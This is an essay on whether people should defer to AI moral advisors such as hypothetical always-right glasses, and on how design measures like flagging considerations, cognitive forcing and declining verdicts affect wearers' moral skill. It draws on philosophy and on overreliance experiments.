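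A person who defers may gain a correct belief without the feelings that fit it. Someone can learn from an expert that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera and remain unmoved by it. Similarly, the team leader could learn that disclosing her colleague's treatment would be wrong and feel nothing at the thought of doing it. She may also fail to connect the belief with her other beliefs. For example, she might protect his privacy because she was told to, but keep gossiping about clients without seeing that the same reason counts against it.

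Pointing to greater accuracy does not answer this criticism, because Howell already grants that the actions may be right. Hills replies more convincingly that a person who "just sees" that she should help the needy may not care much about it either, and that a belief first held on trust can later connect with the rest of what she thinks and feels. Children begin by taking moral beliefs on trust, as Howell himself says they must. His argument therefore identifies a real risk, but psychologists would have to find out how often adults who rely on good advice stay at this stage.

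### What the wearer owes to other people

Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, thinks these accounts pay too much attention to the individual. People often judge by intuition without understanding why, for instance in trolley cases, and few philosophers object. She argues that people object instead to leaving the work to somebody else. Nobody minds if a friend calculates the tip, but a person is expected to try to think through a moral question before deferring.

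Fileva traces this expectation to an idea of shared moral government, common in Western societies, in which every capable adult has a duty to help find out what is right. Both arguments and intuitions help, since one person's unease may alert everybody else to a mistake. If the team leader only repeats what her glasses recommend, she no longer helps her colleagues catch mistakes.

Fileva favors sharing the work partly because even the wisest authority may overlook something. This reason does not apply to glasses that are always right, but somebody would have to establish that they were, and a community that had given up moral reasoning could not do so. Her other reason is dignity. She cites the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, who trusted his employer's judgment for decades and later reflects that he can't even say he made his own mistakes. With better advice he would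 have had fewer regrets, but he could hardly have claimed the good decisions as his own.

In *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, Jones and Schroeter (2014) hold that deliberating well with others sometimes requires limited deference. Pearlman and Williams propose a duty to defer to marginalised people about harms they have experienced, though other considerations can override it. If the absent colleague says that public talk about his illness is degrading, the team leader does not serve the community by insisting on working out alone whether it is.

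### Whether a machine has the standing to advise

The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects to machines as moral advisers, in an argument that the ethicist Nikolaj Møller summarises in Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability* (2022). According to Sparrow, it can be appropriate to follow moral advice from someone with moral authority, who has something to say and can stand behind it. Such authority requires wisdom, compassion and trustworthiness. People recognise these qualities partly through facial expression, body language and tone of voice, and a machine that lacks these cues cannot show that it has the qualities.

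Møller offers a counterexample to each step. A paralysed veteran who speaks through a machine can still give wise advice, so expression and tone are not essential. A trusted friend can vouch for an adviser whose wisdom you have never seen. Henry, a shy man with a stutter and no air of authority, may still be an excellent judge of Christian ethics whom his family does well to follow. Møller concludes that better judgment is what matters, and glasses that are always right have that by definition.

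The example of the veteran answers the point about faces and voices well, and engineers can also give glasses a warm voice. But unlike the glasses, the veteran can be held accountable if his advice turns out badly. The team leader therefore has less reason to treat a recommendation from the glasses as settling her responsibility, though this does not show that the recommendation is false.

### The case for deferring

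The philosopher David Enoch starts from the people a mistake would harm. As Fileva reports his argument, when the moral stakes are high, the need to get things right can outweigh the reasons against deferring. Suppose the team leader judges 80% of such cases correctly and the glasses judge all of them correctly. If she decides 50 cases for herself, she will get about 10 wrong, and those mistakes will harm other people. It is hard to see why her colleague should lose his privacy so that she can exercise her judgment.

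Enoch's argument also counts against a device that only points out moral considerations. If the device can identify the right answer but doesn't give it, the wearer may do a wrong that the answer would have prevented. If a life were at stake and the device were always right, its maker would find it hard to defend withholding the answer. The best defence of withholding answers is that nobody knows of a device that is better than its wearer at weighing a promise against a team's needs. If a device were right in only 75% of cases, a wearer who is right more often would make more mistakes by deferring to it.

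Enoch thinks something can be missing from a correct moral judgment taken on trust. He suggests that people want moral judgment to be an emotional achievement as well as an intellectual one. Fileva replies that a person can properly judge a distant disaster terrible without feeling distraught.

Sliwa argues that people are bothered by other features of the standard examples of deference, not by deference itself. As Hills summarises her view, some examples involve people who do not know that killing the innocent is wrong, and their ignorance is the troubling part. Others involve disputed questions such as eating meat, where a reliable adviser is hard to find. In a third group, the person seems to be avoiding responsibility. Without these complications, asking someone can be a valuable way to learn what is right.

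In many ordinary cases, refusing moral advice looks more like vanity than integrity. Hills quotes the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising its subtler forms, and who should have taken the word of the women around him. Møller imagines someone who suspects that a colleague is being harassed but worries that friendship is biasing his judgment, so he asks somebody outside the company.

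Fileva asks what remains for Sliwa to defend if deference is suspect in both obvious and disputed cases. Peter's case seems to be the answer, since his question is hard for him but not deeply disputed. Glasses that were always right would extend the defence to disputed questions. The team leader might still be at fault if she consulted them to avoid thinking about her colleague, but the fault would be in her motive.

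### When the glasses only flag

Most of these criticisms have little force if the glasses display only "You promised to keep this private." In Hills's terms, the glasses supply the reason (*q*) and leave the wearer to reach the moral conclusion (*p*). By Howell's definition, she is not deferring on the moral question, provided the promise sustains her decision. Her colleagues still get her own judgment, as Fileva wants, and the glasses need no moral authority to remind her of a promise she can remember.

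Hills's list, however, does not include the ability to notice *q* without help, because every ability on it begins with information about *p* or *q*. A wearer could understand every consideration shown on the lens and still overlook everything else. How worrying this is depends on what she misses. Forgetting a week-old promise is an ordinary lapse, but a person who needs a flag to notice that the colleague beside her is crying may lack some of the feeling that Howell counts as part of virtue.

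Flags could also narrow the shared reasoning that Fileva values. If everyone in an office wore glasses that flagged the same moral features, they might all think hard and still discuss only those features.

### The Whispering Earring

In Scott Alexander's short story "The Whispering Earring" (2012), a magical earring first tells each new wearer that she would be better off taking it off. If she keeps it on, it advises her on major decisions, and its advice is always better than what she would have thought of herself. Later it tells her what to eat for breakfast, and eventually it directs her individual muscle movements in a rapid language of its own. Its wearers become prosperous and well loved, but after they die, their brains are found to have withered in the regions for thought and grown in those for reflex.

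The story makes gradual surrender easy to imagine because no single piece of advice is worth refusing. A wearer who follows the advice about her career has no obvious reason to ignore it about breakfast. Each time, she gains something and gives up only one more decision.

But the story assumes much of what it seems to show, including that the advice expands, that everyone known to have disobeyed it regretted doing so, and that wearers lose their ability to think. The earring's first piece of advice is that the wearer would be better off without it. If the earring is always right, this settles the main question, because the loss must then outweigh a lifetime of success. Someone who doubts that can reject the premise. The earring also advises on what is better for the wearer, which may differ from what she owes to other people, and it never gives her reasons to weigh.

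Someone wearing glasses that only flag considerations could similarly stop paying attention for herself. The team leader might start by relying on them to notice when something was told in confidence, then to notice when somebody is upset, and eventually stop looking for anything herself. She would still make every decision, but only about what the glasses displayed.

### Moral deskilling and satellite navigation

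The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that this kind of loss could happen, and calls it moral deskilling. As Landes and colleagues present her argument, people become good at morality through repeated practice under the right conditions, including practice in paying close attention to what matters in a situation. If a machine does this work, they practise less and the skill weakens. They could still do the right thing throughout, because the machine would make up for the skill they had lost.

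The usual comparison is with satellite navigation. Landes and colleagues cite research linking reliance on it to a loss of orientation skills, and note that drivers who follow an app learn their way around a new place more slowly. Similarly, an experienced team leader who relies on the glasses might lose a skill she has, and a teenager who grew up with them might never acquire it.

A lost sense of direction matters little to someone whose phone always works. If moral skill were valuable only for its results, losing it would matter just as little to someone whose glasses were always right, as long as she wore them. But real glasses run out of battery, and people take them off to swim or sleep. Landes and colleagues call separation from the adviser "decoupling", and point out that users who never learned the reasons would then be no better off than before they had it. That concern would not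 apply to a device that was always right and always on, but Vallor's would. Vallor argues that moral skill is worth having for itself, and that people who could not be just or compassionate without machines would be "diminished as creatures".

The comparison with satellite navigation is weaker for flags, because navigation tells the driver where to turn, as a recommendation would, while a flag is closer to pointing out a landmark. A driver also soon discovers a wrong turn, but someone who overlooks a promise may never hear about it. Without feedback, people can practice the same mistake repeatedly, so the team leader may have learned little about confidentiality from years of unaided conversations.

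Flags could supply that feedback. After several reminders about things people told her in confidence, she might start to recognise such moments before the lens lights up. She might equally stop looking because she expects a reminder. Both could happen, making her better at noticing confidences and worse at noticing whatever the device does not cover.

### Whether moral struggle is worth keeping

In *What Do We Have to Lose*, Frank (2019) asks whether people lose anything when morality becomes easy. She assumes that the technology gets morality right, as in the case of the always-right glasses. In her imagined "moral Shangri-La", drugs, lighting, smells and software steer everyone towards good behaviour. People there seldom struggle with temptation, agonise over a decision or feel guilty afterwards.

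Frank describes four ways such struggle might lead to moral progress, by which she means discovering new values or becoming sensitive to new sources of harm. Guilt may make people reflect on how they live. Distress may push them to act, as when a nurse reports a practice that the hospital would not let her change. Different people's struggles may produce new ideas, such as nonviolent resistance. And someone who finds morality difficult is less likely to become complacent.

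Frank rejects the conclusion that progress requires struggle, because there are other ways to achieve it. If an electronic prompt reminds a doctor to greet patients warmly, the doctor may have more energy to judge whether a patient with mild dementia can refuse life-saving treatment. People who behave well in one area may also notice that they are being inconsistent in another. Frank suggests that acceptance of lesbian, gay and bisexual people's rights drew attention to the treatment of transgender people in this way. Struggle can also do damage, since distressed nurses may burn out or become numb to ethical problems.

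This is a good argument that struggle isn't necessary, but a weaker one that progress would continue without it. A doctor can spend the saved effort on paperwork, and someone who follows prompts unthinkingly may never see the inconsistency. Frank also leaves open whether struggle has value of its own.

Drawing on Adam Smith, Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator* argues that people lose practice at moral judgment when they defer. Smith thought that people judge themselves by imagining how an impartial spectator would see them, and that this gets easier with practice. The essay compares asking an AI system instead to sending someone else to the gym. The comparison fits a device that recommends what to do, but a flag such as "How would he feel if he heard this?" might prompt the wearer to do the imagining.

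Effort might also matter because it makes moral improvement an achievement. In *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, Gordon, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compare a woman who spends years becoming honest and patient with another who gets the same character from a pill. The second may deserve less credit. Gordon and colleagues think this objection is much weaker when a technology helps a person respond to moral reasons rather than producing the improvement by itself. They also share Enoch's concern, asking how many people should suffer mistreatment while someone improves the slow way.

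Frank's replies to two older objections fit flags better than they fit most of the technologies she discusses. An Aristotelian may object that a prompted person does not act from virtue, but a prompt could help build the habit. A Kantian may object that a prompted person does not act from duty, but someone reminded of a duty can still act from respect for it.

### What happens when the glasses come off

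A trial could find out whether flags train attention or weaken it. Researchers would randomly assign people to wear glasses that flag, glasses that recommend, or identical glasses that give no messages. After several months they would take all the glasses away and test how well everyone noticed moral features without help. Suppose, with invented figures, that the test scenes contain 11 ethical issues and that people notice these numbers on average:

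| Group | Before the trial | During the trial | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses that flag | 4.0 | 6.5 | 3.4 |
| Glasses without messages | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |

A maker who measured only performance with the device would report a success. The effect on the wearers' ability without the device is the change in their score minus the change in the controls' score, or (3.4 − 4.0) − (4.2 − 4.0) = −0.8 issues, which would be evidence of deskilling. A positive figure would suggest that the wearers had learned from the flags, and a figure near zero would suggest that the flags had little lasting effect.

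People used to prompts may need time to readjust, so the researchers should test them again some months later. They should score the kinds of issue the device flagged separately from those it never mentioned, because a gain in one could hide a loss in the other. They should also test judgment in new cases, since a wearer might notice fewer issues but still reason well about the ones she notices. A quiet interview would miss lapses that happen only under pressure, so some scenes should resemble the team leader's call.

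The trial would need about 175 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between them, at the usual 5% significance level (2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 174).

Two of the experiments on moral advice meet only some of the conditions for testing whether deferring weakens a person's own moral judgment. The Hong Kong researchers retested people two weeks after they last had the steering chatbot, but didn't test their ability to notice anything new. The American cadets had their assistants long enough to form habits, but nobody measured how well they judged once the assistants were taken away.

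## Design measures that keep the decision with the wearer

A device that only flags moral features can still end up deciding for its wearer if she treats each flag as the answer or stops looking for moral features herself. Designers have proposed several ways to prevent this. The table shows how five of them might work for the team leader.

| Measure | What she would see or hear | What it is meant to prevent |
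|---|---|---|
| She states a view first | An hour before the call: "What will you say if someone asks why he is away?" The reminder appears after she answers. | Starting from the device's view instead of her own |
| Evidence for and against each option | "Giving the reason: helps the team plan, breaks your promise. Giving only the date: keeps your promise, may seem evasive." | Accepting one answer without considering others |
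| Uncertainty and gaps | "Possible promise, last Thursday. Part of the conversation was not recorded." | Trusting a doubtful flag, or taking silence as permission |
| Less help as she improves | A full sentence at first, later a vibration, eventually nothing | Moral deskilling |
| No verdict on request | She asks "Should I tell them?" and the lens displays the considerations again. | Handing over the decision |

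*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that studies of overreliance have mostly used multiple-choice questions with right and wrong answers. Moral decisions often have no agreed answer, so the results of these studies apply to them only partly.

### Stating a view before the device speaks

People who see advice first tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Asking for their own view beforehand is a form of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting quick judgment at the moment of decision, as medical checklists also do. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals and chose a similar-tasting replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In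 one design, people answered before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then revise. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they clicked a button to see it.

When the AI was wrong, people using these designs chose the same wrong ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8%. But people without any AI found it 49% of the time, so the designs undid less than half of the harm from wrong advice. Over all the questions, the designs made no significant difference (57% against 56%), probably because they also led people to reject some correct suggestions. Making people answer first worked no better than making them wait or click.

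The forcing designs also helped some people more than others. They reduced agreement with wrong suggestions from 77% to 57% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. The drop among other participants, from 50% to 37%, was not statistically significant. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and they resisted wrong advice best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Liking and trust fell significantly only among those who enjoy effortful thinking, so the wearers who benefit most from such a measure could be the most likely to switch it off.

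Later trials have not settled which kind of forcing works. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-generated plans and drafts, some with planted errors. People missed errors least often when they first had to identify the plan's assumptions, and most often when they had to imagine changing one of its steps, but neither group differed significantly from people who faced no such question. Asking both questions brought no clear gain. Participants still rated the question about changing a step as more helpful. A further analysis, adjusted for differences between people and tasks, found lower odds of accurate feedback with the assumptions question than with none (odds ratio 0.45).

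*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial closest to a moral judgment. In it, 150 people in Spain read witness testimony about three defendants and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. In the last case, a fictitious AI system contradicted the testimony. Of those who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it. But when those who had judged first then saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change their answer, only 43% were right, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34% at the same step.

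Only 25 of the 150 adopted the system's wrong assessment, while 67 chose "medium", so the bad advice mostly made people unsure. Stating a view first apparently did little to protect them from the advice. The military cadets in the earlier study had also made a choice before hearing advice, and about half still changed it.

The measure can also make good advice less useful. In the two cases where the system was right, 63% of people who saw its assessment first judged both correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged alone. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in trials, radiologists who formed their own view first were less likely to use AI advice, even when the AI was more accurate.

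In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 doctors diagnose written cases with an AI assistant. The doctors scored 85% when the assistant went first and 82% when it went second, which was not a significant difference. Since the assistant alone scored nearly 90%, the trial provides little evidence about resisting bad advice. Doctors who went first pasted their answers into the system, which had instructions to analyse the case independently. In a sample of cases, its list still contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. Similarly, the software may give the team leader more reasons for openness if she says she will explain the absence because a leader should be open. It could avoid this by writing its flag before processing her answer.

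This measure would hardly work during the call, because stating her view aloud could mean telling the team the reason. She also has no view to state about a promise she has forgotten. The measure suits a rehearsal before the call, when she has time to answer and then reconsider.

An experiment could test whether judging first makes people harder to sway without needing a right answer to the moral question. It could use the "weight of advice", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists among the usual measures. This is how far a person moves toward the adviser's answer, divided by the distance between that answer and her first one. If she rates the wrongness of telling the team at 40 out of 100, the adviser rates it at 80 and she moves to 60, the weight is 0.5. The experiment would also need to compare people who judge before getting advice with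 people who get the advice first. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), everyone judges two trolley dilemmas, reads an AI counterargument aloud and judges again, so the design cannot show the effect of judging first.

### Evidence for and against each option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", in which the user picks an option to examine and the system supplies evidence for and against it. The system may also filter out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it need not recommend any. Miller wanted people to rely on evidence instead of a recommendation, and to control which options they explore.

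Le and colleagues tested a version in which people judged whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. The system calculated how strongly each feature *x* of the house supported each price band *h*:

weight of evidence = log [*P*(*x* | *h*) / *P*(*x* | not *h*)]

If 60% of high-priced houses have a fireplace but only 20% of other houses do, a fireplace has a weight of log(0.6/0.2) ≈ 1.1 in favour of a high price. A negative weight would count against a high price. People who saw the evidence for all three price bands, but no prediction, made better judgments than people who saw the system's prediction and its supporting evidence. They also relied less on wrong predictions, though they made slightly less use of correct ones.

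*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) did not find this benefit. Participants estimated how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income, with a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. In the evaluative version, they could press separate buttons to see the evidence for and against. Their estimates were not significantly better, and they engaged with the evidence only superficially. Le and colleagues had displayed the evidence by default, which may explain the different results, although the tasks also differed. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that adding AI-written analysis to predictions about income and reoffending also did not significantly change people's accuracy or reliance.

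The format carries over to moral decisions better than the arithmetic. Sales records can be used to count how often expensive houses have fireplaces, but counting how often right decisions involve keeping a promise requires first agreeing on which decisions were right. The promise is also part of what would make telling the team wrong, whereas a fireplace is only a sign of a high price. The lens can therefore list the promise under "against", but any number beside it would be the designer's moral opinion. Labels have the same problem. Le and colleagues describe a scale for evidence that runs from "decisive-against" to "decisive-in-favor", but labeling the promise "decisive against telling them" would give the wearer a verdict.

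Covering every option takes space and time, so this measure also suits preparation better than the call itself. Requiring points for and against every option can also make a bad option look respectable. If John, the prejudiced bystander, saw "avoids trouble for you" opposite "the officer is abusing someone", he might think the question was evenly balanced.

### Showing uncertainty and what the device missed

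People often rely on a system without knowing how reliable it is. Agudo and colleagues give the example of RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only about 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk reoffend. The two figures are not directly comparable, because officials also review its other ratings. But the system does not display its poor record, so officials probably do not know about it.

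Showing a confidence figure has not worked reliably as a remedy. In the meal experiment, one comparison group saw "The AI is X% confident in its suggestion" whenever the AI was unsure, and did no better than people who saw only the explanation. Wording may matter more. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which first-person expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure", could reduce reliance on a chatbot's answers. Lower reliance helps only if people become more wary of wrong answers than of right ones.

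General warnings have had mixed results too. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified items with the help of a biased AI system. In two, people who were warned made fewer errors and followed the biased advice less. In the third, the warning did not stop people from following wrong suggestions while they used the system, but it made them less likely to repeat its bias when they later worked alone.

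For the team leader, a notice about a particular gap would be more useful than a general warning. If she reads "Other speakers not heard", she knows that the glasses may have missed the question because she is wearing headphones. If she reads "No recording of last Thursday", she knows not to take the glasses' silence as permission. The software can report that a microphone was off, but not what it would have picked up, and it cannot report a misunderstanding it has not detected. She would also soon stop noticing a notice that is always on the lens.

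A confidence figure makes sense for a factual claim, such as that the wearer made a promise, because someone could check whether flags marked 70% are right about 70% of the time. Nobody could check "80% confident that the promise outweighs the team's needs" in this way, and displaying it would amount to a recommendation. The device should therefore show confidence figures only for facts.

### Giving less help as the wearer improves

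The glasses could begin with a full description, reduce it to a vibration once the team leader usually notices for herself that something was said in confidence, and eventually stay silent. The threshold for speaking would cause some of this fading. For example, the glasses might flag a confidence only when the chance that she has overlooked it exceeds 10%. If she overlooks 40% of confidences at first and 5% a year later, these flags would have stopped by then. Flags about danger to life, with a threshold of 0.1%, would almost never fade.

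There appear to be no trials of moral help that is gradually withdrawn as the wearer's skill grows. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) comes closest, but it adapts an assistant to the user's trust instead of her skill. When trust is high, the assistant also gives an argument for a different answer. A moral advisor could do this for a wearer who accepts everything it flags. But trust is a poor guide to skill, since a perceptive wearer may trust the device because she has checked it often.

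Koon suggests that wearers may learn something from flags because flags appear in the situation itself, while reasoning skills taught in a classroom often fail to transfer to the tasks where people need them. But people can learn a device's mistakes as well as its strengths, as the experiments with the biased classifier suggest.

To find out what she notices unaided, the device has to withhold flags, which puts her colleague's privacy at risk each time. A safer method is to ask her in the evening whether anything she heard that day should stay private. How the device asks matters. In *Designing KRIYA*, Zhu, Yoo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 students who had tried a wellbeing companion with invented data. The students found its prompts for reflection supportive or pressuring depending on the emotional framing. Good answers to the evening question would not replace the test with the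 glasses removed.

### Declining to give a verdict

A wearer who has to weigh the considerations herself may ask the device for the answer. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) distinguishes asking an AI system for a decision or moral judgment from asking it for a strategy or other perspectives. A device that gives no verdicts would respond to requests for a decision or judgment with a strategy or other perspectives. If the team leader asked "Should I tell them?", it could display the promise and the team's need, and suggest that she ask her colleague what she may say.

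In an experiment with 520 people, warmer and more positive perceptions of AI went with more requests for decisions and judgments. A friendly voice could therefore lead wearers to ask more often for verdicts the device won't give. In their review of the field, *The impact of intelligent decision-support systems on humans' ethical decision-making*, Poszler and Lange (2024) distinguish systems that guide the process of an ethical decision from those that guide its outcome, and propose that the consequences for users depend on the kind of system. That is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested whether refusing a verdict makes people think more or just sends them to another chatbot.

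The main objection to refusing is that it is paternalistic. The team leader is an adult who has asked a clear question. People often ask friends for moral advice, and choosing whom to ask is itself a decision. If the device withholds an answer to make her a better person, its maker is overriding her wishes for her own good. Refusing may also harm someone else, as Enoch stresses in arguing for deferring.

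This objection is strong when a maker withholds verdicts to improve people's characters. It is much weaker when the maker withholds them because nobody has shown that the device gives good ones, just as a pharmacist can decline to diagnose a rash without being paternalistic. It is also weaker if the wearer chose the setting. She might decide on a calm Sunday that she doesn't want verdicts during calls, and make the setting take a day to change so that the device holds her to her own decision.

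A blanket refusal to give verdicts also treats settled questions like disputed ones. If John asks whether he should report the officer, a neutral list implies that decent people could choose either option. The device could make clear that the considerations are very unequal, but that is nearly a verdict. Accepting this in a few clear cases is more honest than pretending that refusal is always neutral.

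### When somebody is in immediate danger

Suppose her absent colleague collapses during the call, and the ambulance crew asks the team leader what treatment he has been receiving. She hesitates because of her promise and asks the glasses what to do. The glasses should display "Tell the crew what you know." A list of considerations would waste time, and he almost certainly did not mean the promise to cover an emergency.

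The case for an exception is that the usual reasons for withholding an answer barely apply. People mostly agree on the aim, and the wearer mostly lacks time or practical knowledge. If she thinks for too long, someone else is harmed. The exception should therefore cover only cases of serious and imminent harm in which the recommended step is widely accepted and does little damage if the device is wrong.

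That last condition matters because the device will often be wrong. With a threshold of one in a thousand, as many as 999 out of 1,000 messages that barely meet it would be needless. That error rate is acceptable for "Check whether he is all right", but not for an instruction to start chest compressions, which needs much better evidence. The step must also be safe for the wearer, since an instruction to confront an attacker could get her hurt. Makers could be tempted to extend the exception to embarrassment or lost money, so the device should record each use and show her afterwards why it gave the instruction.

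### Where the measures conflict

Anything that makes it harder to defer to the device also makes it more tiresome to use. Suppose the device would show each of 100 people 10 correct flags and 5 wrong ones a month. Suppose 90 people keep a plain version switched on, but only 60 keep using one that makes them think before it shows a flag. Suppose also that they follow wrong flags at the rates from the meal experiment, 64% with the plain version and 48% with the other.

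| | Plain version | Version with forcing |
|---|---|---|
| People who keep it on | 90 | 60 |
| Correct flags received | 900 | 600 |
| Wrong flags followed | 288 | 144 |

Forcing halves the number of wrong flags that wearers follow, from 288 to 144, but makes them miss 300 correct ones. This is worthwhile only if following a wrong flag does more than about twice as much harm as missing a correct one (300/144 ≈ 2.1). Two-thirds of the reduction in errors comes from people who switched the device off, since 60 users of the plain version would have followed only 192 wrong flags. A maker who reported only the total would be crediting the design with errors avoided because people stopped using the device.

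The measures also conflict with each other. Listing considerations for every option leaves no room on the lens to show gaps in the recording. Fading removes flags when the wearer may have started to rely on them. A notice that "flags about confidences are now off" gives the wearer another message to read.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision substantially. The team leader could get a question before a call about an absent colleague's work, no question before a routine call, and a plain reminder if the colleague's work comes up unexpectedly. But the software would have to predict which calls warrant a question, and its worst mistakes would be on calls that looked routine.
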